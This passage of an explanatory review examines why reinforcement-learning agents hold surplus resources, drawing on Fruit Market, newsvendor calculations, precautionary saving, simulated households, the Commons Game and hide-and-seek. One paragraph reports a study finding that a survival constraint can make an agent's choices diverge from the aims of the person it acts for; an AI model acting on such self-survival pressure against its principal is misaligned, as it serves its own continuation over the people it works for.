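The hunger ablation partly supports the idea that spare fruit is a buffer, since agents stopped carrying it when running out was no longer penalized. But without the penalty they also failed to trade, and the restricted population shows that trade alone can make agents carry extra fruit. The surplus could therefore be missing in No Hunger because agents didn't need a buffer or because they didn't trade.

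A cleaner test would keep the hunger penalty and remove trade. Johanson and colleagues came close to this when they replaced the offer actions with simpler ones for dropping a fruit on the ground or giving one to the nearest player. Agents tried these actions a few times and then almost entirely stopped using them. Because these agents could go hungry but did not trade, their inventories would show whether hunger alone sustains a surplus. However, the published results for these runs cover only how often agents used the actions.

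The designers also built in an incentive to carry spare fruit. Their first version of Fruit Market, in 2018, had no hunger penalty, and its agents failed to trade. Johanson and colleagues say that the penalty encourages agents to carry surplus fruit in case they get hungry later. The rules do not discourage storage either, since fruit never rots and a heavy load does not slow a player down. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to keep a reserve through ordinary reinforcement learning when the rules reward it. It gives no reason to expect agents to accumulate fruit without such an incentive. Retraining agents under different rules cannot show what reasons, if any, an individual agent has for keeping its fruit.

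The ablation also did not vary uncertainty on its own. Agents in Fruit Market face a lot of uncertainty, because the map changes every episode and other players may strip a tree first. An apple farmer waiting on a ripe banana tree also has about a one in five chance of getting nothing for 30 steps, which is long enough to go from full to hungry. Removing the penalty left these risks in place and changed only their consequences. The merchant experiments cut the number of trees, which made the supply less reliable but also reduced its average. To isolate uncertainty, an experimenter could compare trees that always regrow in 50 steps with trees that take a random time averaging 50.

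### Later versions and a related world

In May 2022, Johanson and colleagues announced that Fruit Market would join Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent test worlds. The documentation page *Fruit Market* describes a port of the Melting Pot version, which has 16 players, 12 possible offers and a beam for holding, pushing and pulling other players. The page lists ways trade can break down, such as players creating local monopolies by blocking the movement of fruit, but does not report how much fruit players carry. Hunger also affects players' stamina, and players may freeze briefly when their stamina runs low. Repeating the hunger ablation in this version would therefore mean removing hunger's effect on stamina as well as the hunger penalty.

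In some of the chemistry worlds in the same suite, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an agent earns a small, steady reward for holding a particular molecule. Agents learn to do this easily and then often have trouble discovering anything better. Carrying fruit in Fruit Market earns no reward in itself, so a full inventory there needs another explanation.

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) got agents to trade without a hunger penalty or built-in offers. Four agents gather fruits and greens by day and spend the night around a campfire, because they lose reward in the dark elsewhere. At each step they automatically eat 0.1 units of each food they hold, earning a reward of 0.1 for eating one food and 1 for eating both. A typical patch holds five units, enough for 50 steps, and a day and night together last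 48. An agent that empties one patch therefore carries almost exactly what it will eat before the next day's food appears. It also earns 1 for each newly grown unit it picks up, so a large harvest is rewarding even before the agent eats.

Slow eating keeps food in the agents' inventories here, much as the hunger penalty does in Fruit Market. For about 45,000 training iterations, the agents ate their own stock through the night. Then they began to drop half-units for each other to pick up, and exchange eventually settled at about nine fruits and nine greens over three nights. The gain is large because an agent can earn 25 from eating 2.5 units of each food, but only 5 from eating five units of one.

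Reciprocal exchange failed to emerge when Garbus and Pollack weakened the pressure on agents to gather in one place for long periods, so carrying spare fruit was not enough to produce it.

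## Why uncertainty makes a reserve worth its cost

The hunger penalty explains why a Fruit Market player gains by carrying spare fruit, but not how much it should carry. The right amount depends on how far the player's need can vary and on what it loses by carrying too little or too much. The argument that uncertainty justifies a reserve has four premises:

1. The agent cannot predict exactly how much it will need or when it can restock.
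2. Running short costs more than holding a unit that goes unused.
3. The resource keeps until the agent needs it.
4. The agent cannot borrow or buy the resource at the moment it runs out.

If all four conditions hold strongly enough, the agent earns a higher return by holding a buffer above its expected need. A late supply has the same effect as a larger need, because the agent will use more before it can restock.

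### The best size for a store

Suppose an agent fills its store and then uses 1, 2, 3 or 4 units before it can restock. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so its expected need is 2 units. Each unit left over reduces the agent's reward by 1 for storage, and each unit it lacks reduces the reward by 8.

An agent that holds 2 units has one left over half the time, at an average cost of 0.5. It lacks one unit with a probability of 0.1 and two units with a probability of 0.2, which costs 0.8 + 3.2 = 4.0 on average. The same calculation for larger stores gives:

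| Units held | Average cost of leftovers | Average cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The agent does best to hold 4 units, twice its expected need. If it knew it would need exactly 2, it would hold 2 and lose nothing. Uncertainty therefore justifies a buffer of 2 extra units. The agent will have something left over four times out of five, and half the time it will use only one of its four units. An observer who saw only the leftovers could easily mistake the reserve for waste.

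A reserve is no longer worthwhile if a missing unit costs 2. Holding 2 units then costs 1.5 on average, compared with 1.6 for 3 units and 2.0 for 4, so the agent should hold only its expected need, even though a missing unit still costs twice as much as a leftover one.

The general rule comes from adding one unit at a time. Let D be the need, m the cost of a missing unit and h the cost of a leftover one. The q-th unit prevents a shortage if D is at least q, and otherwise it is left over. It is worth adding when

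m × P(D ≥ q) > h × P(D < q)

which is the same as

P(D < q) < m/(m + h)

The agent should keep adding units until the probability that its store covers its need reaches m/(m + h). Operations researchers call this fraction the critical ratio and the problem the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. With a shortage cost of 8, the critical ratio is 8/9, or about 0.89. Three units cover the need with a probability of 0.8, so the agent should add a fourth. With a shortage cost of 2, the ratio is about 0.67, and two units cover the need with a probability of 0.7, so two are enough.

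In this example, the third unit is worth holding once the penalty for a missing unit exceeds about 2.3, and the fourth once it exceeds 4. If the penalty is below 1, the agent should hold only one unit, even though it will run short half the time. Uncertainty can therefore also justify holding less than the expected need.

The agent in this example is risk-neutral, meaning that it minimizes its average cost regardless of how much the cost varies. It keeps a reserve only because shortages cost so much more than leftovers. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is also risk-neutral, because it is trained to maximize expected return, so it can learn to keep a reserve without being risk-averse.

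### When a premise fails

An agent that can predict its need has no use for a buffer. It may still have to store resources, but these are part of its need. In the simplified fruit world, for example, the agent keeps one fruit for a known gap between harvests.

Spoilage increases the loss from each leftover unit. If the unit keeps, the agent can use it next time and loses only what it takes to store it. If it rots, the agent also loses the effort of collecting it. Suppose this raises the loss per leftover unit from 1 to 3. The critical ratio falls to 8/11, or about 0.73, and the best reserve falls from 4 units to 3. If units rot before the agent can use them, extra units prevent no shortages, so the agent should hold none.

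Borrowing limits the loss from a shortage. An agent that can always borrow a missing unit at a total loss of 2, including repayment, never takes the loss of 8, so its best store is 2 units. But a loan may not be available when the agent needs it, because a bad harvest can leave possible lenders short as well.

Agents can also insure each other by sharing a store. Suppose two agents have the same uncertain need as before, and their needs are independent. Separately, they should hold 4 units each, or 8 in total. If they share, 5 units cover their combined need with a probability of 0.83 and 6 units with a probability of 0.92, so they should hold 6. Each agent's share of the buffer falls from 2 units to 1 because they rarely have high needs at the same time. If their needs always rose and fell together, sharing would not reduce the buffer.

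### Prudent saving

Economists have a second explanation for reserves, which does not require a separate penalty for running short. In this explanation, a household decides how much of its income to consume now and how much to save. Each extra unit it consumes adds some utility, called marginal utility, but less than the unit before. With no interest and no discounting, the household does best when marginal utility now equals expected marginal utility later, since otherwise it could gain by shifting consumption between the two periods.

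A household whose utility is the logarithm of its consumption c has a marginal utility of 1/c. If it has 10 units now and will receive 10 more next period, its marginal utility is 0.1 in both periods, so it saves nothing. If it will instead receive either 5 or 15 units with equal probability, its expected income is still 10, but without savings its marginal utility would be 0.2 after the low income and 0.067 after the high one, an average of 0.133. The first unit it saves is therefore worth a third more than if it consumed that unit now, and the household does best to save about 1.1 units.

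This extra saving requires marginal utility to be convex, meaning it rises faster as consumption falls than it declines as consumption grows. Disliking risk is not enough to produce it. A household with quadratic utility prefers a certain 10 units to an even chance of 5 or 15, but its marginal utility falls in a straight line as consumption rises. Its average marginal utility at 5 and 15 units therefore equals its marginal utility at 10, so the gamble gives it no reason to save more.

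Leland made this argument in 1968. In 1990 Kimball named the property prudence and measured it by −u‴/u″, where u″ and u‴ are the second and third derivatives of utility. This measure is 2/c for logarithmic utility and 3/c for a utility of −1/c. A household with a utility of −1/c would save about 1.5 units in the example instead of 1.1.

In the 1990s, Deaton and Carroll studied households that are impatient and face limits on borrowing. Such a household would spend all its wealth if its income were steady, but it keeps some in reserve when its income is uncertain. In Carroll's version, the household saves when its ratio of wealth to income is below a target and spends down its wealth when the ratio is above it. Precaution alone therefore does not lead the household to accumulate without limit. In 1994 Aiyagari modeled a whole economy of households that cannot insure against their own income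 shocks, and researchers have since used his model to test learning agents.

A reinforcement-learning agent is prudent only if its reward function makes it so. A constant reward of 1 per fruit eaten does not make an agent prudent. An agent rewarded with the logarithm of its consumption has a reason to save against a bad period, even though it is still risk-neutral about the reward itself.

### When running out is final

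A reserve can be worth far more if running out ends the episode, because the agent then loses all its later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that would otherwise earn 1 per step indefinitely loses 100 in discounted reward by dying, compared with 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Fruit Market players cannot starve, so they do not face this risk.

A survival threshold can make an agent cautious or reckless. Suppose an agent dies unless it has at least 5 units at the end of the day. It can choose a safe option that adds 1 unit, or a gamble that adds 6 units or takes away 4 with equal probability. Both options add 1 unit on average.

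An agent that starts with 6 units should take the safe option, which always leaves it with 7, because the gamble would leave it with 2 half the time. An agent that starts with 2 units should gamble, because the safe option leaves it with 3, which is too few to survive, while the gamble gives it an even chance of ending with 8.

The threshold also makes some spare units worth more than others. An agent that starts with 3 units has an even chance of surviving if it gambles. One more unit would let it survive by playing safe, so that unit is worth half of everything the agent could earn later. If the agent starts with 2 units, one more would still leave it short under the safe option. A poor agent may therefore see no benefit in saving a little, even when saving a lot would help it greatly.

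Ornia and colleagues studied this kind of problem in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (NeurIPS 2025). They used a survival bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and has to stop for good once its resources run out. They found that this constraint can make a reward-maximizing agent either risk-averse or risk-seeking. They also warn that the agent's choices may then conflict with the aims of the person it acts for, who may not face the same constraint. In the example above, someone who cared only about the average number of units gained would have no preference between the safe option and the gamble.

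### What learning households save

An agent may not learn to hold the reserve that these arguments justify. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign of failure. Saving problems are a useful test because economists can often calculate the best policy and compare it with what the agent learned.

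In *Solving Heterogeneous General Equilibrium Economic Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hill, Bardoscia and Turrell (2021) tested one household over 20 steps. Its wage is 1 for the first 10 steps and 0.5 for the rest, and the household can anticipate the fall. It chooses how much to consume and how long to work. It may borrow, but it has to end with neither savings nor debt.

Under the best plan, which has an exact formula, consumption falls by 3% per step, in line with the discount factor of 0.97, and does not change suddenly when the wage is cut. To follow this plan, the household must have saved about three and a half steps' worth of consumption before the cut.

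After roughly two minutes of training on a laptop, the household's consumption differed from this plan, the exact solution, by about 1% on average. That average does not distinguish consuming too much from consuming too little, so it does not show whether the household saved too much. The method also used the known budget equation to compute each action, whereas a Fruit Market agent has to learn what its actions do.

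The problem that Hill and colleagues call precautionary saving contains no shocks. The household knows its income will fall and saves for it, and it can also borrow. The result therefore shows that a learner can spread consumption over time, which is easier than learning how large a reserve to keep against events that may never happen.

Random income makes the problem much harder. In *An Economy of Neural Networks* (2021), Kuriksha used a version of Aiyagari's economy in which each household's productivity changes randomly from year to year. Households cannot borrow, and their utility is shaped like −1/c, where c is consumption, so they have reason to save against bad years. They discount the future by a factor of 0.96 per year and earn 3.29% interest, which is slightly too little to make saving worthwhile if their income were steady.

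Each household's policy is a small neural network that takes in the household's wealth and productivity and outputs how much to save. The household learns by re-examining past years. If saving one more unit would have added more utility the following year than it took away at the time, training raises savings in similar situations. The household also considers some randomly generated situations it has not experienced. Each household lives for 100 years, and a parent makes its decisions for the first 20 using the best policy.

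Kuriksha simulated a weaker and a stronger type of learner. The stronger type had a larger network and a longer memory, and it updated its policy 200 times per year instead of 50. The weaker learners held more wealth on average than they would have under the best policy with the same income shocks. But 15.7% of them had less than two months' income in savings, compared with 7.2% of the stronger learners and 2.6% of households that followed the best policy.

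The weaker learners would have needed 13.6% more consumption, and the stronger ones 4.3% more, to be as well off as households with the best policy.

Households that saved nothing were often stuck. Their networks output negative savings, which the simulation replaced with zero. After a small change to the network, the output was still negative, so the household's savings and utility stayed the same and the network had no signal to learn from. Among the weaker learners, 90% of the households with almost no savings were in the same position two years later, compared with 51% under the best policy.

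Other households saved far too much. They were rich and consumed so much that small changes in consumption hardly affected their marginal utility, so their mistakes led to only small corrections. Some saved as much as they could, and Kuriksha had to cap wealth at about twice the highest level that households with the best policy reached. The households received no reward for wealth itself, so any savings beyond the best level were excess. Extra savings can therefore come from a failure to learn, even where a smaller reserve would be sensible.

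Unfamiliar situations made these errors more likely. Children of poorer parents more often ended up with extreme wealth, while children of richer parents more often ended up with nothing. Both groups had learned from their parents' circumstances and made larger mistakes when their own wealth fell outside that range.

Learners in another simulation departed from the best policy in the opposite direction. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2026) simulated 50 households whose income depends on whether they have a job. Each quarter, an employed household has about a 6% chance of losing its job, and an unemployed household has about a 39% chance of finding one. While unemployed, a household receives 47% of its usual income.

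The households start with the value estimates of a household that knows these probabilities and follows the best policy. They then learn from their own experience for 50 quarters, without estimating the chance of losing a job. Overall, they consumed more than they would have under the best policy, and so kept too little in reserve. But those with more unemployment in their past consumed less than others with the same current wealth and income. The difference in consumption between a past without unemployment and one spent entirely unemployed was about 4% of an employed household's quarterly income. Kaplowitz notes that the effect is about a tenth as large as one economists have measured in American households, though the two studies use different time periods.

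When a household loses its job, the outcome is worse than its network predicted, so training lowers the network's value estimates, most sharply near the household's current savings and less at higher savings. The estimates then rise more steeply with wealth, which makes another unit of savings look more valuable. In a separate test, Kaplowitz put one household through four quarters of unemployment. Afterwards, consumption under its policy was lower than under the best policy at low levels of wealth, but higher at high levels. A household that was employed throughout consumed too much at every level of wealth.

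*Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) models 20 households that, unlike Kuriksha and Kaplowitz's, affect one another. Everyone's savings go into shared production and so change everyone's wages and returns. The households face random changes in technology and random job losses. Gabriele and colleagues compared them with a standard model that Krusell and Smith published in 1998.

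Before training, the households had hardly any savings. After training, they saved and, like households in the standard model, consumed a much larger share of their wealth when they were poor than when they were rich. In the run that Gabriele and colleagues describe in detail, the Gini coefficient of wealth, which is zero when everyone has the same wealth, was 0.18, compared with 0.25 in the original model. This comparison does not show whether the households saved the right amount.

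Gabriele and colleagues also trained a single household and found that it learned the best policy. In the simplest version, where no capital lasts into the next period, the best policy is for the household to consume 1 − 0.36 × 0.95, or about 66%, of its wealth. That share doesn't depend on how much technology varies, so the household could match it without learning anything about reserves.

| Study | What changes income | Compared with | Result |
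|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | A wage cut known in advance | Exact solution | Consumption about 1% off, in either direction |
| Kuriksha | Random changes in productivity | Best policy | Weaker learners hold more wealth on average, but more learners of both types have almost none |
| Kaplowitz | Random job loss | Best policy | Too little saving overall, but less consumption after past unemployment |
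| Gabriele and colleagues, 20 households | Random job loss and technology changes | Published model | Similar consumption pattern, wealth somewhat more equal |

Learners can therefore save well for a predictable fall in income. When income is random, they hold reserves, but these are often too large or too small.

### What should make a reserve larger or smaller

If an agent's surplus is a buffer, it should grow when uncertainty increases or shortages become more harmful. It should shrink when the resource becomes harder to store or spoils faster, when insurance becomes available, or when the agent discounts future rewards more heavily.

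If need is normally distributed, more uncertainty increases the best store only when shortages are worse than leftovers of the same size. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best store is μ + zσ, where z depends on the critical ratio. At a ratio of 8/9, z is about 1.22, so doubling σ doubles the reserve, zσ. If shortages and leftovers are equally bad, z is zero and the best store equals the mean however much need varies. If shortages are less bad, z is negative and more uncertainty makes the best store smaller.

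Rare disasters are another exception for a risk-neutral agent. Suppose it needs 2 units with a probability of 0.95 and 20 units with a probability of 0.05. At the original costs of 1 per surplus unit and 8 per missing unit, a third unit would reduce expected shortage costs by only 0.4 and add 0.95 in expected storage costs. The agent should therefore hold 2 units, less than its expected need of 2.9, even though its need varies widely. If a shortage would kill the agent, holding 20 could easily be better.

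To test the effect of perceived risk, Kaplowitz calculated the best policy for a household that overestimates its chances of becoming and staying unemployed by about half. That household consumes less at every level of wealth, as the argument predicts. But because the policy was calculated, not learned, this does not show that a learner would respond the same way.

The evidence on impatience comes from learning agents. In *Tax Credits and Household Behavior*, Dwarakanath, Dong and Vyetrenko (2024) trained three households with discount factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 in a simulated economy. When the government paid tax credits every quarter, less patient households saved less and consumed more. With annual credits, the most patient household again saved the most, but the other two saved similar amounts. The households also received reward for holding savings, so a patient household had reason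 to save even without risk. The result fits the prediction but does not establish that the savings were a buffer.

In another experiment, Dwarakanath and colleagues divided all tax revenue equally among the households as credits. This is a form of insurance, since a household receives the same credit however little it earns. Savings rose, even though insurance should lead households to keep a smaller buffer. However, the households had trained without credits, so they had no chance to learn to rely on them. The credits also gave them more money to save.

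Gabriele and colleagues made some households' savings earn no return and lose 2.5% of their value per step. Those households learned to consume almost everything they had. The argument predicts that such losses will shrink the reserve, but keeping almost nothing is surprising. In this model, an unemployed household earns no wage, and its reward is the logarithm of its consumption, which falls steeply as consumption approaches zero. It should therefore benefit from keeping at least a small reserve. These households may have learned to save too little, although Gabriele and colleagues do not compare the learned policy with the best one.

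Experimenters can use the same predictions to distinguish a buffer from a learning failure. If they retrained agents in a world where borrowing is cheap or shortages do little harm, a buffer should shrink. The wealth of Kuriksha's over-savers might not shrink, because their savings were already far above what risk could justify. Experimenters would have to retrain the agents for each version of the world, since a fixed policy cannot respond to a change in these conditions that it does not observe.

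## Why rivals make a larger store worth having

Most of the simulated households that learned to save faced bad luck but no rivals. Rivals add a different risk, because they compete for the same resource and change their behaviour as they learn. They give an agent four more reasons to hold a surplus.

| Motive | What the store does | What makes it pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Secures units that rivals would otherwise take | Rivals cannot reach the supply, or there is always enough for everyone |
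| Denial | Keeps rivals from using the resource | Rivals have a substitute, or their loss brings the holder no gain |
| Protection against theft | Leaves the holder enough after a theft | Nobody can rob the store, or a thief takes everything |
| Bargaining strength | Lets the holder refuse a bad offer and wait | Agents do not trade, or prices are fixed |

An agent can have more than one motive for picking a fruit. Picking the last ripe one secures it for the agent and keeps it from a rival. To call this denial, a researcher has to show that the agent would leave the fruit if rivals had no use for it.

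### Picking early

In the simplified fruit world, suppose an agent has just eaten and will be hungry at step 30. One ripe fruit hangs on a nearby tree, and no other will ripen until step 40. If the agent is alone, it can leave the fruit on the tree until step 30. The fruit is then worth about 7.8, the same as if the agent had carried it.

If rivals have a 2% chance of taking the fruit at each step, there is only a 55% chance that it will still be there at step 30, so leaving it is worth about 4.3. At 5% per step, leaving it is worth 1.7. The agent does better to pick the fruit immediately, even though the tree is as reliable as before.

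Rivals add to the uncertainty of an agent's supply, so fruit picked early serves partly as a buffer. But rivals, unlike the weather, respond to what the agent does, so preparing for a scramble can start one. Suppose four agents each need two fruits before the trees bear again, and eight fruits are ripe. If all four pick only when they are hungry, nobody goes short. If one takes four fruits early, the other three need six but have only four left, which gives them a reason to pick early as well.

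Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied such a scramble in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). In their Commons Game, apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. Once agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there until the next episode. Agents get a reward for each apple they collect, and they can fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit brings no reward or penalty, but the target loses harvesting time and the attacker spends time chasing and aiming.

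An agent that trained alone learned to harvest sustainably, leaving enough apples for the stock to recover. When agents trained in groups, apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes, and the total harvest was close to its peak. The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through an episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

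From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to remove one another with the beam, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful too. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the stock lasted through the episode and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Agents that trained without the beam harvested much less sustainably.

Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it maintained a healthy stock of apples and collected more than they did. The other agents generally exhausted the rest of the map. When every agent had the beam, walls that made regions easier to defend led to more unequal harvests. The first agent to learn to defend a region could keep most of the reward for a long time. On one map, where some regions had more apples than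 others, the other agents never caught up.

Agents can't carry apples in this game, so they race to harvest them before rivals do, but they don't build up a store. The territory holder did leave some apples on the ground as a reserve, but it had to, because picking the last ones would have ended regrowth. Its behaviour suggests that an agent able to exclude rivals has less reason to fill its inventory, since apples left in a defended area are safe and multiply. Testing this would require a version of the game in which agents can carry apples.

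### Locking away the ramps

Hide-and-seek is a clearer example of denial. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. At each step, hiders got a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite reward, so anything that lowered the seekers' reward raised the hiders' by the same amount.

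Agents could lock an object in place, and only their own team could unlock it. The first 40% of each 240-step episode was a preparation phase in which the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward. Touching or locking objects never earned a reward in itself.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to jump inside. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders had learned to defend against this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building the shelter.

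In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders did not need the ramps for their shelters. If locking an object counts as holding it, both ramps were surplus and the hiders hoarded them. They began doing so only after the seekers had learned to use ramps, which suggests that they were responding to the seekers. A direct test would be to retrain both teams in a world where seekers cannot climb. If the hiders lock ramps to keep the seekers from using them, they should then leave the ramps alone.

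Locking the ramps eventually stopped working. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building the shelter. Locking the boxes is a less pure case of denial than locking the ramps, because the hiders needed some of the boxes for the shelter.

Hiders in this game also gave up little to deny objects to their rivals, because they had no reward to lose during the preparation phase and locking an object took only time. But they often ran out of time. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues found that the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often could not lock them all in time. Denial would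 be less attractive in a world like Fruit Market, where an agent would have to stop harvesting to do it and would share the benefit with every other competitor.

### Food that others can steal

The threat of theft can make the best store larger or smaller. If an agent needs two units and a thief will take half of the store, the agent has to hold four. In general, if a thief takes a fraction f of the store, the agent has to hold need/(1 − f). But if the thief takes everything, no store is large enough, and the agent does better to eat its food immediately or find a safer place for it.

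In the campfire world of Garbus and Pollack, an agent's inventory is safe from rivals because agents can take food only after another agent has dropped it. To trade, an agent drops half a unit and waits for its partner to do the same before they swap places. Garbus and Pollack tested how well agents protected these offers by taking control of some of the agents. When a controlled agent tried to take food without giving any, its partner always retrieved the food it had offered. Outsiders, however, stole from seven of the eight trading pairs, and some pairs then refused to trade any further.

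Agents in those pairs kept food they would otherwise have traded because it might be stolen. They gave up more reward this way than they protected, since losing half a unit reduces an agent's total reward by about 0.5, while a completed exchange adds about 4.5. Dropping food is therefore worthwhile if the partner reciprocates more than one time in ten. Garbus and Pollack suggest that agents may guard their offers so strongly because this pushes partners to give something in return.

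In one of Garbus and Pollack's five main trials, the threat of interference led an agent to give food away. It dropped some of its spare greens for a neighbour and traded with a third agent while the neighbour collected them. When the researchers prevented it from leaving this food, the neighbour interfered with the trade. They compare this to tolerated theft, an idea from anthropology in which an owner lets others take food because the food isn't worth defending. The behaviour also appeared in three of ten further trials in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

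Agents in those further trials sometimes had more of the plentiful food than they could ever eat. Early in training, they often dropped some of it without getting anything in return, because keeping it earned no extra reward. The presence of other agents was therefore not enough to make them keep a surplus.

Crops are more exposed to rivals than food in an inventory, because a farmer has to do the work long before the harvest. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), agents choose between gathering a wild plant for a small reward and growing a more valuable crop. A weed outcompetes the crop unless agents remove the weed, carry water and spread seeds. Summer and winter last 20 steps each, and an episode covers about 25 years.

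Groups of four agents learned to farm when wild plants were scarce and the discount factor was high. At a discount factor of 0.999, a harvest one year away keeps 96% of its value, compared with 67% at the 0.99 used in Fruit Market. Agents with plenty of wild plants kept foraging even at 0.999. When Hamon and colleagues gradually made wild plants scarce and then plentiful again, agents that had switched to farming did not switch back.

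Farming did not emerge in groups of more than about five agents. Hamon and colleagues attribute this to cheaters, which harvest crops without helping to grow them. Suppose tending a plot lowers an agent's reward by 2, the harvest adds 10, and every agent is equally likely to get it. A lone farmer gains 8. In a group of five, the farmer expects a harvest of 10/5 = 2 and breaks even, and in a larger group it loses. The real threshold depends on how fast crops grow and how close the other agents are. It rose to about ten when agents kept their positions from one episode to the next.

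Hamon and colleagues found that farming spread in larger populations when they let successful agents multiply, even though cheaters could multiply too. An agent whose total reward passed an upper threshold produced a copy with the same policy, and an agent that fell below a lower threshold disappeared. The population grew to its limit of 32. Hamon and colleagues call this social learning, but it is closer to inheritance, because no agent learns by watching another.

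These agents could carry seeds and water, but harvesting a plant gave its reward immediately, so they could not store food. Hamon and colleagues list the lack of storage as a limitation. Their experiment therefore shows how theft discourages investment in future food, but it doesn't test how theft affects the size of a store. If agents could store their harvest, a farmer might bring it in early to keep it from cheaters, but the crop would be less valuable because it gains value as it matures over the summer.

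An older and simpler model, in *Food for all* (Angourakis, Santos and colleagues, 2015), simulates 100 households that each need 0.5 units of food per period. Their supply varies from 0 to 1 unit and averages 0.5. A household with more than it needs chooses whether to put all the extra into its own store or a shared one. A household that falls short draws on its own store and, if it has contributed often enough, on the shared one.

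Every 50 periods, each household compares how often it had enough food with a target. If it met the target, it becomes more likely to repeat the choice it made most often. If not, it becomes less likely to do so. This is a very simplified form of reinforcement learning, because each household learns only one probability.

With a moderate target, sharing was most common when households had to contribute at least half the time to use the shared store. Under that rule, private stores persisted only if they preserved food very well. When anyone could use the shared store, populations that started with mixed habits never became fully cooperative, although populations that started by sharing usually kept sharing. Requiring households to contribute every time also undermined sharing, because a household that failed to contribute once lost access and had no reason to contribute again.

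A household that takes from an open store without contributing has much the same effect as a thief, and the access rule limits the damage. But Angourakis and colleagues made households store everything they had left over, so the model shows where households keep food, but not how much they would choose to keep. The households also could not build a lasting surplus, because their average supply only matched their need.

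### Holding out for a better price

A store can improve an agent's position in a trade even if the agent never uses it. Suppose two agents can gain 10 in total from a trade, and only one of them has a store of food. If they fail to agree, the agent without food will lose 6 in hunger penalties before it meets another partner, while the other will lose nothing. In the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how two sides divide a gain, each side gets what it would have had without a deal plus half the benefit of agreeing. That benefit is 10 + 6 = 16, so the hungry agent gets −6 + 8 = 2 and its partner gets 8.

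If the first agent has enough spare food to cover the wait, the benefit of agreeing is only 10 and each side gets 5. The spare food raises the agent's share by 3 even though the agent doesn't eat it. It would add nothing if the price were fixed or if another partner were available immediately.

Evidence that learning agents store food for this reason is thin. Agents in Garbus and Pollack's world can see how much food nearby agents carry, so they could offer less to a partner that is running out. They ended up trading at close to one for one even when patches of one food held six units and patches of the other held four, where one might expect them to trade three units for two. In Fruit Market, prices did depend on local supply. Neither result isolates the effect of a trader's own reserve.

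A more direct test would give randomly chosen Fruit Market players some extra fruit and compare the offers they accept with those the other players accept. If the extra fruit strengthens their bargaining position, they should hold out for better prices. To show that agents store fruit to bargain better, an experimenter would also need to retrain them with fixed prices and see whether their stocks shrink.

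### Ordering more than one needs

If a supplier divides scarce stock in proportion to orders, a buyer can get a larger share by ordering more than it needs. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, identified this over-ordering as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the distortion grows towards the start of the supply chain.

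Suppose two shops can each sell 10 units. Half the time the supplier has only 10 units in total, which it divides in proportion to the orders, and otherwise it can fill every order. Each missing unit costs a shop 8 and each leftover unit costs it 1. If both order 10, each gets 5 in a shortage. If one orders 20 and the other still orders 10, the first gets 6.7 and the second 3.3. The larger order lowers the first shop's average cost from 20 to 18.3, even though it leaves the shop with 10 unsold units when there is no shortage.

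If the shops order z and y units, the first gets 10z/(z + y) in a shortage. It should increase its order until the expected gain from asking for one more unit equals the expected cost of having that unit left over:

0.5 × 8 × 10y/(z + y)² = 0.5 × 1

Since the second shop faces the same problem, both end up ordering 20 units, twice what they can sell. They still get only 5 each in a shortage, and when stock is plentiful each has 10 left over. Their average cost rises from 20 to 25. A lone shop that would get 5 units in a shortage whatever it ordered has no reason to order more than 10. The incentive to over-order also disappears if the supplier divides scarce stock according to past sales.

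Competition for scarce stock also produces surpluses in practice. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* analyses 1,370 days of transactions between one supplier and 73 stores, covering 3,251 products. When stock ran low further up the supply chain, stores rushed to build private stocks before the shortage reached them. These runs increased measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19%. Because the study covers real businesses, it shows that competition can enlarge stockpiles but not that reinforcement learning leads agents to build them.

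*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shared Resources for Inventory Management* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning problem with a similar rationing rule. A separate agent orders each product in a shop, and all the products share limited storage. If deliveries exceed the available space, the simulation discards the same proportion of each. When that proportion is 20%, an agent must order 12.5 units to receive 10, but it also pays for the discarded units, which discourages it from inflating its order.

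Ding and colleagues' training method treats each agent's effect on the shared space as negligible. An agent trained this way has no reason to order less to leave space for other products. To measure how much excess ordering this causes, a researcher could retrain the agents with separate storage for each product, keeping the total space the same, and compare their orders.

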